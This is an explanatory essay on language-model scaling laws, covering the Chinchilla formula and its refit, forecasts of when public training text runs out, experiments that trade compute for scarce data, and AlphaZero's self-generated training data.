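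To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb, although the direct test compared only one pair of large models.

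Part of the disagreement with Kaplan came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that a run ends with fine adjustments. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model and measured the loss of shorter runs partway through, before those adjustments. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made shorter runs look worse than they were and contributed to the advice to favour larger models. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

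### Chinchilla's two shortages

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with losses calculated using natural logarithms.

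For Chinchilla, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The data term is 0.163, because 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517. The predicted loss is 1.936. It would be 1.853 for an infinitely large model trained on the same text, and 1.773 for a model of Chinchilla's size trained on unlimited text. On these figures, limited text added about twice as much to the loss as limited model size.

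Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. One error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates Chinchilla's data term by 15 per cent. The other arose because the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as Hoffmann's group later confirmed.

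| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Published constants | Same constants, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that no model can avoid (*E*) | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.936 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| With infinite size | 1.853 | 1.836 | 1.892 |
| With infinite text | 1.773 | 1.779 | 1.899 |

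With the refitted constants, the two shortages instead add almost equally to the loss, and the fit is too uncertain to establish which adds more, since the standard error of *B* alone is more than half its value. The two should be nearly equal if Chinchilla was close to the best split between model size and text. At the best split, a slightly larger model with slightly less text has the same loss, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. Both products are 0.028 in the refit. With the published constants they are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit, which contradicts the original paper's other two methods, and about 20 under their own.

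Gopher was clearly trained on too little text for its size, whichever constants are used. Its size term is 0.05 with either set, while its data term is 0.25 with the published constants and 0.13 with the refit.

### Reading too little and having too little

Under either set of constants, Chinchilla was limited by compute rather than by the supply of text. The data term depends on how many tokens the model was trained on, and all of Hoffmann's runs used less than one full pass through the available text. DeepMind could have trained Chinchilla on more text by using more computing, but without that computing, extra text would have gone unused. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the data term as covering both a finite sample and a finite number of training steps, which Bottou treats as separate sources of error.

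A better test of a text shortage is to keep the text fixed while computing power grows. Suppose no text existed beyond the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. If the model still read everything once, all extra computing would have to go into making it larger. With the refitted constants, the loss would fall as follows.

| Computing, compared with Chinchilla | Fall in loss, text fixed | Fall in loss, text growing with size |
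|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 times | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Unlimited | 0.081 | 0.157 |

A developer with no new text would still get 85 per cent of the full benefit from the first tenfold increase in computing, 58 per cent from the second and 39 per cent from the third. Because the benefit shrinks gradually, a developer could pass the point where text runs out without seeing any sudden change.

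These figures are probably too favourable to the developer with fixed text. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts, and the 100-fold case has only 0.2. *Skaling* (2026) also raises doubts about treating the two shortages as separate. In its formula, size and data interact, and in its fullest comparison this roughly halved the error in predicting runs with more data than those used for the fit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the simple sum also fails when models train on the same text repeatedly.

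### How fast text grows

Under the square-root rule, a developer whose computing power grows fourfold every year must double its training text every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute has recently grown four to five times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at about five times for the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models and 2.5 times for the size of training data sets. The square root of five is about 2.2, so data sets have grown roughly as the rule suggests.

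The supply of text grows much more slowly, but recent papers use a weakly supported figure for its growth. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says that web data grows by a factor of 1.03 a year, while the computing that developers spend on training grows by a factor of 4. It cites Epoch's work on training compute, which explains the factor of 4. It also cites *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), which estimates that text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, grows by anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent a year.

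The 3 per cent probably comes from one of two other figures in the paper. Text on an average web page has grown by 2 to 4 per cent a year since 2013, and the number of internet users is also growing by 2 to 4 per cent a year. Growth in page length equals growth in total text only if the number of pages stays constant. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, but Villalobos and colleagues find this surprising. They suggest Google may be limiting the index, or dead links may be offsetting new pages.

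The paper also gives a higher estimate of growth. Villalobos and colleagues calculate from the user statistics of large platforms that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, including text that search engines cannot reach. They put the accumulated total at 3,100 trillion, so new text would add roughly 6 to 16 per cent a year.

The stock's true growth rate matters fairly little, because demand grows much faster. If the stock grew by 10 per cent a year, after ten years it would be 1.9 times as large as if it had grown by 3 per cent. Data sets have historically grown 2.4-fold a year, according to the same paper, and at that rate developers would use up the extra text in nine months.

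The growth of the web is also no longer a reliable measure of growth in human writing. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as evidence that web data grows roughly linearly, and concludes that data will be the limit in the long run. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 about one crawlable page in four contained AI-written or AI-edited text, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. At that pace, the number of pages without such text falls unless the total number of pages grows by about 11 per cent a year. Older human text survives in archives, so the stock does not shrink, but it may be growing by less than the size of a crawl suggests.

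### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 version replaced these dates with a single forecast for all usable public text, which compares the estimated stock of that text with the estimated size of the largest data set a developer will use each year.

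To estimate the stock of text, Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of Google's index from the number of results for 100 test words. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At about 7,000 bytes of text a page and four bytes a token, 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion.

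*Will we run out of data?* then adjusts its estimate of the stock of text for quality and repetition. Experiments with filtering suggested that developers could use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text without making their models worse. Experiments with repeated reading suggested that several passes could make a data set as useful as one three to five times its size. In their summary of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock after these adjustments at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

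The estimate of demand is the average of two projections. One continues the historical growth of data sets, 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from a forecast of computing power, *C*, and applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes 6*ND* operations. Under the rule, *N* is *D*/20, so *C* equals 6*D*²/20 and the data set needed is the square root of 20*C*/6. The median estimate is that demand will reach supply in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run would by then take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

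The forecast date also depends on how much text developers use per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model takes less computing each time someone uses it, so developers often train one on far more text than the rule recommends. Epoch AI lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. If all developers exceeded the recommended ratio by a factor of 5, the forecast date would move to 2027, and a factor of 100 would have moved it to 2025.

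The 2022 forecast for high-quality text failed because its estimate of the stock was too low. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that good training data had to be about half books, papers and other curated text, and estimated the stock at 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, which made the stock five times larger. Training on the same text more than once multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Almost all of this increase came from developers learning to use text that already existed.

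### Whether the forecast has held

By October 2026 the forecast interval had begun, but its median date had not yet arrived. The published sizes of training sets followed the projected growth at first, then stopped growing. Epoch AI's table lists 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla in March 2022 and 15 trillion for Llama 3-70B in April 2024, a growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Qwen2.5 used up to 18 trillion in September 2024, but DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion that December and Kimi K2 used 15.5 trillion in July 2025. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's figure would have brought the largest data sets to about 44 trillion tokens by July 2025.

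The pause is hard to interpret, partly because most of these models come from developers who publish their weights, while the companies with the largest budgets often keep their data sets secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra. Developers may have run short of good text or found better uses for their money. Token counts alone cannot show which, because developers choose how much text to use.

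*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states that the largest training budgets already exceed the supply of unique high-quality internet text, and that developers may show a model the best documents as many as 30 times and poorer ones only once. Estimates of computing power allow a rough check. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the leading models of 2024 took perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that a data centre planned for 2026 could support runs of 4 × 10²⁷. By the formula above, those runs need 32 trillion and 115 trillion tokens. The usable 10 to 40 per cent of the indexed web contains 51 to 204 trillion tokens, not counting repetition, so the larger run could need all of it or only about half. The claim that training budgets already exceed the supply therefore requires a stricter standard of quality than the one used here.

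This may also explain why people disagree about whether text has run out. Those who count only the best documents can say it ran out some time ago, while those who count every page that improves a model even slightly can say plenty remains.

### How far the stock stretches

The failure of the first forecast supports the more general objection that the supply of data is not fixed, because scarcity gives developers more reason to find other sources of text or data and to get more out of the ones they have. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that scaling would stall for lack of data at 10 per cent. Villalobos and colleagues themselves think developers will probably overcome the shortage of public human text.

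Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly another quadrillion tokens, but using all of them would delay the point at which training text runs out by only about a year and a half. This text is also private, of lower quality and split among competing companies. Paying ten million people to type new text at 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

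Estimates for images and video vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that these could not prevent a bottleneck. A later analysis by Epoch AI estimated the effective stock, including all such data, at 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. Even the highest figure, 77 times the stock of text, would delay a shortage by only five years if data sets grew 2.4-fold a year. It is also uncertain how much a model learns from a second of video, counted as 30 tokens, about language or anything else people usually ask it about.

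Better methods could make the supply of text last longer, because their gains can compound each year, as demand does. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year. An equal yearly reduction in the text needed would completely offset the growth in demand, but nobody knows how much of the progress comes from using less text. Developers can also train on generated text, which *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes as a way of trading computing for fresh tokens, although such text is sampled from a model rather than gathered from the world.

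Models could keep improving for a time after new text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. Their calculation applies Hoffmann's formula far outside the range of the original experiments.

The formula also suggests that the shortage would look small in average loss. At 400 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the data set when text is forecast to run out, the data term is 0.033 with the published constants and 0.010 with the refit. Doubling the text would lower the loss by only about 0.006 or 0.002, respectively. But a small change in the average can hide a large one in a rare subject, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists medical text, mathematics, good code and languages other than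 English as already acutely short of data.

A total in tokens also doesn't measure what the text is about. A trillion more tokens of conversation would add to the supply but would not show how an untested drug affects the liver. A model could lack that observation while most of the web remained unused for training, and buying every private message in the world would not provide it. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will probably have to learn from their own observations and experiments at some point to go beyond what people know about the world.

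## Experiments with a fixed text and growing compute

Scaling laws fitted to ordinary training runs can only estimate what would happen if computing power kept growing after the text ran out. Researchers can test this directly on a small scale by training models on a fixed sample of text, thousands of times smaller than the web, with as much computing power as the budget allows. As long as the loss on new text keeps falling, the sample still contained something that models from earlier runs had not learned.

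### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to spend more compute on a fixed text is to train on it for more epochs. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that up to four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that the gains then faded quickly. They also fitted a scaling law in which each further epoch helps less than the one before but never hurts.

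Further passes can do harm, because a model that keeps training on the same passages begins to memorise them. Its loss on those passages falls while its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an ordinary model's loss on new text was lowest after about 16 epochs and then rose steadily. Muennighoff's group had also seen such runs, but Kim and colleagues point out that the group left most of them out when fitting the law.

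Kim and colleagues at Stanford University trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, about one 75,000th of what Meta used for Llama 3. They began with the standard recipe, choosing the best learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75. From these results alone, one would conclude that models could learn nothing more from the text.

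### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues restored steady gains by strengthening weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Patterns that recur in many passages push it repeatedly, while the peculiarities of one passage push it only when the model reads that passage. At the peak learning rate of their largest model, the usual setting of 0.1 would take about 6,900 steps to halve a parameter that received no push from the text. The best setting, 3.2, would take about 220.

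With weight decay tuned as well, each larger model did better than the last. The losses fitted the formula

*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The second term roughly halves whenever the model doubles in size, so an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. The largest model they trained had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the ratio in the Chinchilla rule.

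Most comparisons of training methods fix a computing budget and ask which method does best within it. With unlimited computing, only the level each method approaches, its asymptote, matters, and a method that does worse on a small budget may have the better asymptote. Nobody can train an infinitely large model, so the asymptote has to be estimated. The estimate of 3.43 comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to only four points. When Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with different random choices, the estimate moved by at most 0.02, but this does not test whether the curve keeps its shape beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

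If it does, the largest model was limited much more by text than by computing power. The fitted curves predict that doubling its size again would lower the loss by about 0.02, while doubling the text would lower the limit itself by about 0.23. This would make the model clearly data-limited in the marginal sense, but only for this training recipe.

### Averaging many models

Kim and colleagues trained several separate models on the same text and averaged their predictions, instead of training one larger model. The models in such a group, called an ensemble, differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they processed the text.

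Suppose there are three candidates for the next word. One model gives the right word a probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1. Another gives the same three words 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Averaging the two models on a logarithmic scale, as Kim and colleagues did, gives the right word 0.56, because the models differ only on the wrong words. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the models share, so an ensemble has a limit too.

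With members of 300 million parameters, that limit was 3.34, and three members were enough to beat the 3.43 estimated for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues then looked for settings that suited a large ensemble instead of a single model. The ensemble did best when its members trained for more epochs with less weight decay. These members overfitted more, which may have helped by making their mistakes more varied.

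| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best result | 3.75 |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many models, each infinitely large | 3.17 |

The last figure is an extrapolation from extrapolations. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues estimated the limit for an infinite ensemble from ensembles of up to five members, then fitted a curve to the four limits. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Computing replaced 73 per cent of the data in the measured case and would replace 81 per cent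 in the extrapolated one.

The advantage over the standard recipe was about as large with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The ensemble results also show that a shortage of text is hard to diagnose from a single recipe. The 200 million tokens seemed nearly exhausted at a loss of 3.43, but using the computing power differently lowered the loss by at least another 0.1.

### Passing the gains to a smaller model

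Running a large ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids this by training one small model, the student, to imitate a larger model or an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. The student therefore kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

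A student also improved when its teacher was a single model of the same size, reaching roughly the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues had estimated for an infinitely large model. The generated text is sampled from the teacher, so the student cannot contain more information about the world than the original 200 million tokens and the student's built-in assumptions supply. It can still outperform its teacher because the teacher had extracted much less than this limit. Kim and colleagues suggest, following a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, that the student in effect combines what the teacher learned with what a fresh model learns, like an ensemble of two.

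The models with lower loss also answered questions better. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before running any question-answering tests. Their best ensemble then beat the best standard model by an average of 9 per cent on three sets of science and common-sense questions, which makes it less likely that they had merely tuned the models to one measure.

They got a much larger figure when they continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on only 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a collection of mathematical text.

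| Further training in mathematics | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, published settings | 30.6% |
| The same, with smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with repeated passes | 35.8% |
| An ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, published settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of that gain comes from how the models were compared. Smaller batches, meaning that the model reads less text between adjustments, accounted for 3.9 of the 10 points gained on the 4 billion tokens. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches and might have scored higher with them. The base model had also already been trained on a huge amount of other text, so the experiment measures how little extra text such a model needs.

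### A contest with 100 million tokens

In February 2026 the research group Q Labs launched *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an open contest that gives every contestant the same 100 million tokens of web text and ranks entries by their loss on other text from the same source. The main track allows almost unlimited computing, with a practical cap of 64 H100 processors for a week. The table shows some of its records. The last column gives how much text a reference model, trained with the open-source program nanochat, would need to reach the same loss.

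| Date in 2026 | Entry | H100-hours | Loss | Equivalent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model | 6 | 3.402 | 390 million tokens |
| 27 February | Eight models | 54 | 3.264 | 520 million |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 128 | 3.126 | 800 million |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse more of their layers | about 700 | 3.045 | 1.0 billion |
| 31 March | Twenty models, averaged differently | 1,470 | 3.024 | 1.1 billion |
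| 23 April | More models, several new training methods | 2,176 | 3.001 | 1.2 billion |

Q Labs announced on 19 March that it had reached tenfold data efficiency with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models. Much of the progress came from better methods, not only from more computing. By late April, the best entry in a separate track, limited to one hour on eight processors, had a loss of 3.195, lower than that of the February ensemble of eight models, which used nearly seven times as much computing.

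*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further with the same amount of text. Its motivation is Solomonoff's learner, which averages over many explanations of the data instead of choosing one. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so q0 collects many models from each training run. It raises the learning rate to push the model away from its current settings, lowers the rate so that the model settles, and saves a copy, called a snapshot. Each cycle takes two epochs, and two runs of 64 cycles produce 128 snapshots.

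After a warm-up, each new snapshot learns partly from the text and partly by imitating the previous snapshot's probabilities, a form of distillation. A program then uses about 132,000 tokens of separate text to set each snapshot's weight. The best group of eight included only two of the eight snapshots with the lowest individual losses. Like the members of Kim's ensembles, snapshots were most useful when they made different mistakes.

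Eight models trained separately for 32 epochs each, or 256 in total, reached a loss of 3.048. q0 matched that after about 56 epochs and reached 3.003 after 256, or 3.028 if the snapshots did not learn from one another. A larger version with 960 epochs reached 2.987, which Mandal and colleagues equate to 12.9 times as much text. This 3.75-fold increase in epochs lowered the loss by only 0.016, but it raised the data efficiency from 12.0 to 12.9 because the reference model also improves very slowly at this level of loss.

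### The choice of comparison

q0 reached the same loss as nanochat with a twelfth or a thirteenth of the text, a reduction of more than nine-tenths. The reduction looks large partly because nanochat is not a strong model. Mandal and colleagues report that a single model in their setting reached a loss of 3.802 after one ordinary pass over the 100 million tokens. By the same interpolation, nanochat would need about 230 million tokens to match it. The better starting point therefore reduced the text needed by a factor of about 2.3 before anyone repeated the text or averaged any models. If that advantage stayed the same with more text, repetition and averaging would account for the remaining factor of about 5.6, close to the 5.17 that Kim and colleagues estimated.

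*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) shows the same dependence within one experiment. Min trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens and found that the best batch size for repeated text was much smaller than usual. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the largest model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and let it benefit from 20 epochs instead of 8. Adjustments based on fewer sequences are noisier, which probably makes it harder for the model to memorise details. With very small batches, the loss rose again.

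The best model trained on repeated text, using batches of 64 sequences, matched a model trained on about 16 times as much text without repetition in conventional batches of 1,024. When both used batches of 64, it matched a model trained on only 6 to 8 times as much text. The comparison with equal batches is a fairer measure of the effect of repetition, and it implies that repetition reduces the amount of text needed by 83 to 88 per cent. The rest of the apparent gain came from the smaller batch, which also helps models with plenty of text.

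These experiments support the claim that, for a small text, computing can replace about nine-tenths of the data that conventional training would need. Four-fifths is a safer estimate when the comparison is with equally well-tuned methods.

### Hiding words and filling gaps

Weight decay and noisy batches are forms of regularisation, which covers methods that discourage memorising. Xu and colleagues tested another form, masked-input regularisation, in which the model predicts each next token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes memorised strings less useful for prediction, so training favours patterns that still work when words are missing. The method requires more computing per step but no more text.

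With 100 million tokens and strong weight decay already in use, masking lowered the loss at every model size and in all five repetitions. The reduction grew from 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to about 0.03 for the largest, with 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. It also helped with computer code, although they had chosen the settings using ordinary web pages.

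Their evidence from question-answering is weaker. The largest improvement, from 45 to 55 per cent, came on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing scores 50 per cent. Most other scores changed little. Test scores and loss also do not always improve together. Min found a training method that made models 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate at choosing sensible endings for passages but did not consistently lower the loss. A difference of a few hundredths in loss is therefore a poor guide to what a small model can do.

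Masking comes from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. In 2025, groups led by Jinjie Ni and by Mihir Prabhudesai reported that diffusion models did better than ordinary ones when both trained repeatedly on limited text. If so, the standard way of training language models would waste scarce data. But both groups had used the usual weight decay of 0.1.

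| Model with 257 million parameters, 100 million tokens | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Xu and colleagues reproduced the diffusion model's advantage, then removed it by strengthening weight decay in both models. The ordinary model's loss was then 0.06 lower, but it may not be the better model, because the diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its true loss. Results were comparable at two other sizes. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. Diffusion may still have a small advantage, since Xu and colleagues tuned the strong weight decay on ordinary models and used the same values for diffusion.

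### A formula for scarce text

The Chinchilla formula adds one loss for limited model size to another for limited text, so extra text should help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues found otherwise in 20 combinations of model size and text. Having 400 million tokens instead of 100 million helped large models more, presumably because small ones could not make full use of the text they already had. They propose a law called SoftQ:

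*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^ρ + *B*/*U*^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, and *E*, *A*, *B*, α and ρ are constants found by fitting. The terms for limited model size and limited text are in the same bracket, so when one shortage is severe, easing the other helps less. The constant ρ sets how sharply the limit shifts from model size to text. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used to predict runs with 400 million, SoftQ had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. SoftQ also fitted Kim's results much better.

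When text is scarce, a larger model therefore helps less than the Chinchilla formula implies. A developer who used that formula to plan for a text shortage would overestimate the benefit of extra computing power.

A law that fits well within the tested range can still be unreliable far outside it. Xu and colleagues' fit implies that an infinitely large model with unlimited text would have a loss of 0.306, equivalent to giving each correct next token a typical probability of 74 per cent. Kim and colleagues' curves imply a loss between 1.89 and 1.96, or a probability of about 15 per cent. The experiments used different test data, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap, and people's writing is very unlikely to be as predictable as Xu's figure implies. Kim and colleagues' prediction that their gains will persist with much more text also depends on such curves, which were fitted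 to no more than 1.6 billion tokens.

### Whether a better recipe always lowers the limit

Each estimated limit applies to a particular training recipe. Strong weight decay, ensembles and better-chosen ensemble members each lowered the estimate in turn, and the results do not show that 3.17 is the lowest loss achievable with 200 million tokens. For example, Kim and colleagues kept the text in the same order in every epoch. Min found that shuffling it lowered the loss from 3.011 to 2.977 in a comparable setting, and that dividing the documents into new sequences in every epoch lowered it to 2.971. Adding stronger regularisation of the parameters that represent individual tokens lowered it to 2.946, after 32 epochs.

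New ways of using computing power often fail. According to Kim's curves, an infinite ensemble of models with 150 million parameters would do worse than one very large model. Mandal and colleagues found that sixteen models trained for 16 epochs did worse than eight trained for 32. Min got no useful gains from merging separately trained models, adding artificial noise to large batches or shrinking the batch during training. Researchers publish the limits of the recipes that worked, which partly explains the steady fall in the best known limit.

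Any fixed text has a lowest possible loss, but no experiment has found it. Progress in Slowrun and q0 has slowed, which may mean that the contestants are approaching that limit, or only that one family of methods is producing smaller gains.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim, Xu, Mandal and Min used at most 3 billion unique tokens to train models from scratch on repeated text, while developers of leading models have used 15 trillion or more. A model trained on 200 million tokens is still learning grammar and common phrases, which appear in a great many passages. A model trained on trillions has largely learned those, and more of what it lacks may be facts that appear in few documents or none. Averaging many models cannot supply a fact that was in none of their text, so computing may well replace a smaller share of data at that scale.

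Developers would also find it much harder to get enough computing for a larger text. Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters, each making 16 passes over 200 million tokens, takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 11,000 times what the Chinchilla rule gives for a single pass over the same text. Applying the same multiple to 15 trillion tokens gives about 7.5 × 10²⁹ operations, 15 times as many as in the training runs that Villalobos and colleagues expect when public text runs out. If the computing in the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year, developers would reach that level roughly two years after the text ran out.

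More processors can shorten training only so far, because each adjustment to a model depends on the one before. Min extrapolated the best recipe for repeated text to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Training would take 214 epochs, or 22.6 years on about 6,100 H100 processors. Dividing the model among eight times as many processors might shorten this to about six years, and a simulation showed no further gain from adding more. Min calls the example illustrative because it goes so far beyond the measured models. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches or fewer epochs and accept a higher loss. An ensemble shortens training because its members can train at the same time, but in q0 each snapshot must be trained after the one it learns from.

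## Systems that compute their own training data

A student model that learns from its teacher's text is still limited by the original data. In some tasks, most clearly board games, a machine avoids this limit because it can compute new examples and check whether each one is right.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any games between people. It started with a program that implemented the rules of each game exactly. For any position, this program listed the legal moves, produced the position that would follow each one, and determined whether the game had ended and with what result.

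AlphaZero also had a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations. For any position, the network calculated a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Its parameters started with random values, so both outputs were useless at first.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations to choose each move in training. Each simulation started from the current position and followed one line of play, favouring moves to which the network assigned a high probability, that had led to high values so far, or that earlier simulations had rarely tried. When the line reached a new position, the network estimated its value, or the search used the actual result if the game was over. The search then included this value in the average for every move along the line, so later simulations tried moves with high averages more often.

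Suppose the network gives a quiet pawn move a probability of 60 per cent and a rook sacrifice 5 per cent. A few simulations try the sacrifice and reach positions with high values, so later simulations try it more often. By the end, the sacrifice might have 560 of the 800 visits (70 per cent) and the pawn move 160 (20 per cent).

AlphaZero played both sides of each game this way. Afterwards, the training program adjusted the network to reduce

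(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the value the network predicted, π is each move's share of the visits, *p* is the network's probability for that move, and the last term is a form of weight decay. The first term pulls the network's values towards the real results, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards the search's choices. In similar positions, the network will then rate the sacrifice highly from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better choices to imitate. The rules score every finished game, which prevents the network and the search from drifting into a shared error.

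Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games in training. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors for about nine hours. At 40 milliseconds a move, that much processor time comes to about 4 billion moves and 3 trillion simulations.

After training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. Training with the same method took 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

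A chess game has three possible results, so each result supplies at most 1.6 bits of information. The 44 million results together therefore supplied less than nine megabytes. The search gave the network much more detailed guidance, with a target for every move. Computing the targets for a game of about 90 moves took some 72,000 simulations.

### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

AlphaZero started with little information beyond the rules. Silver and colleagues list a grid-shaped layout for the network's inputs and outputs, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length. They also reused most settings from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. None of this includes the fact that a queen is worth more than a knight, or guidance on when to sacrifice a piece.

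Such facts follow from the rules, but deriving them takes an enormous number of steps. AlphaZero's processors carried out some of those steps, and training stored the results in the network. Finzi and colleagues call this stored information epiplexity. AlphaZero also found the most popular human openings by itself. People had worked these out from the same rules more slowly, over centuries of play.

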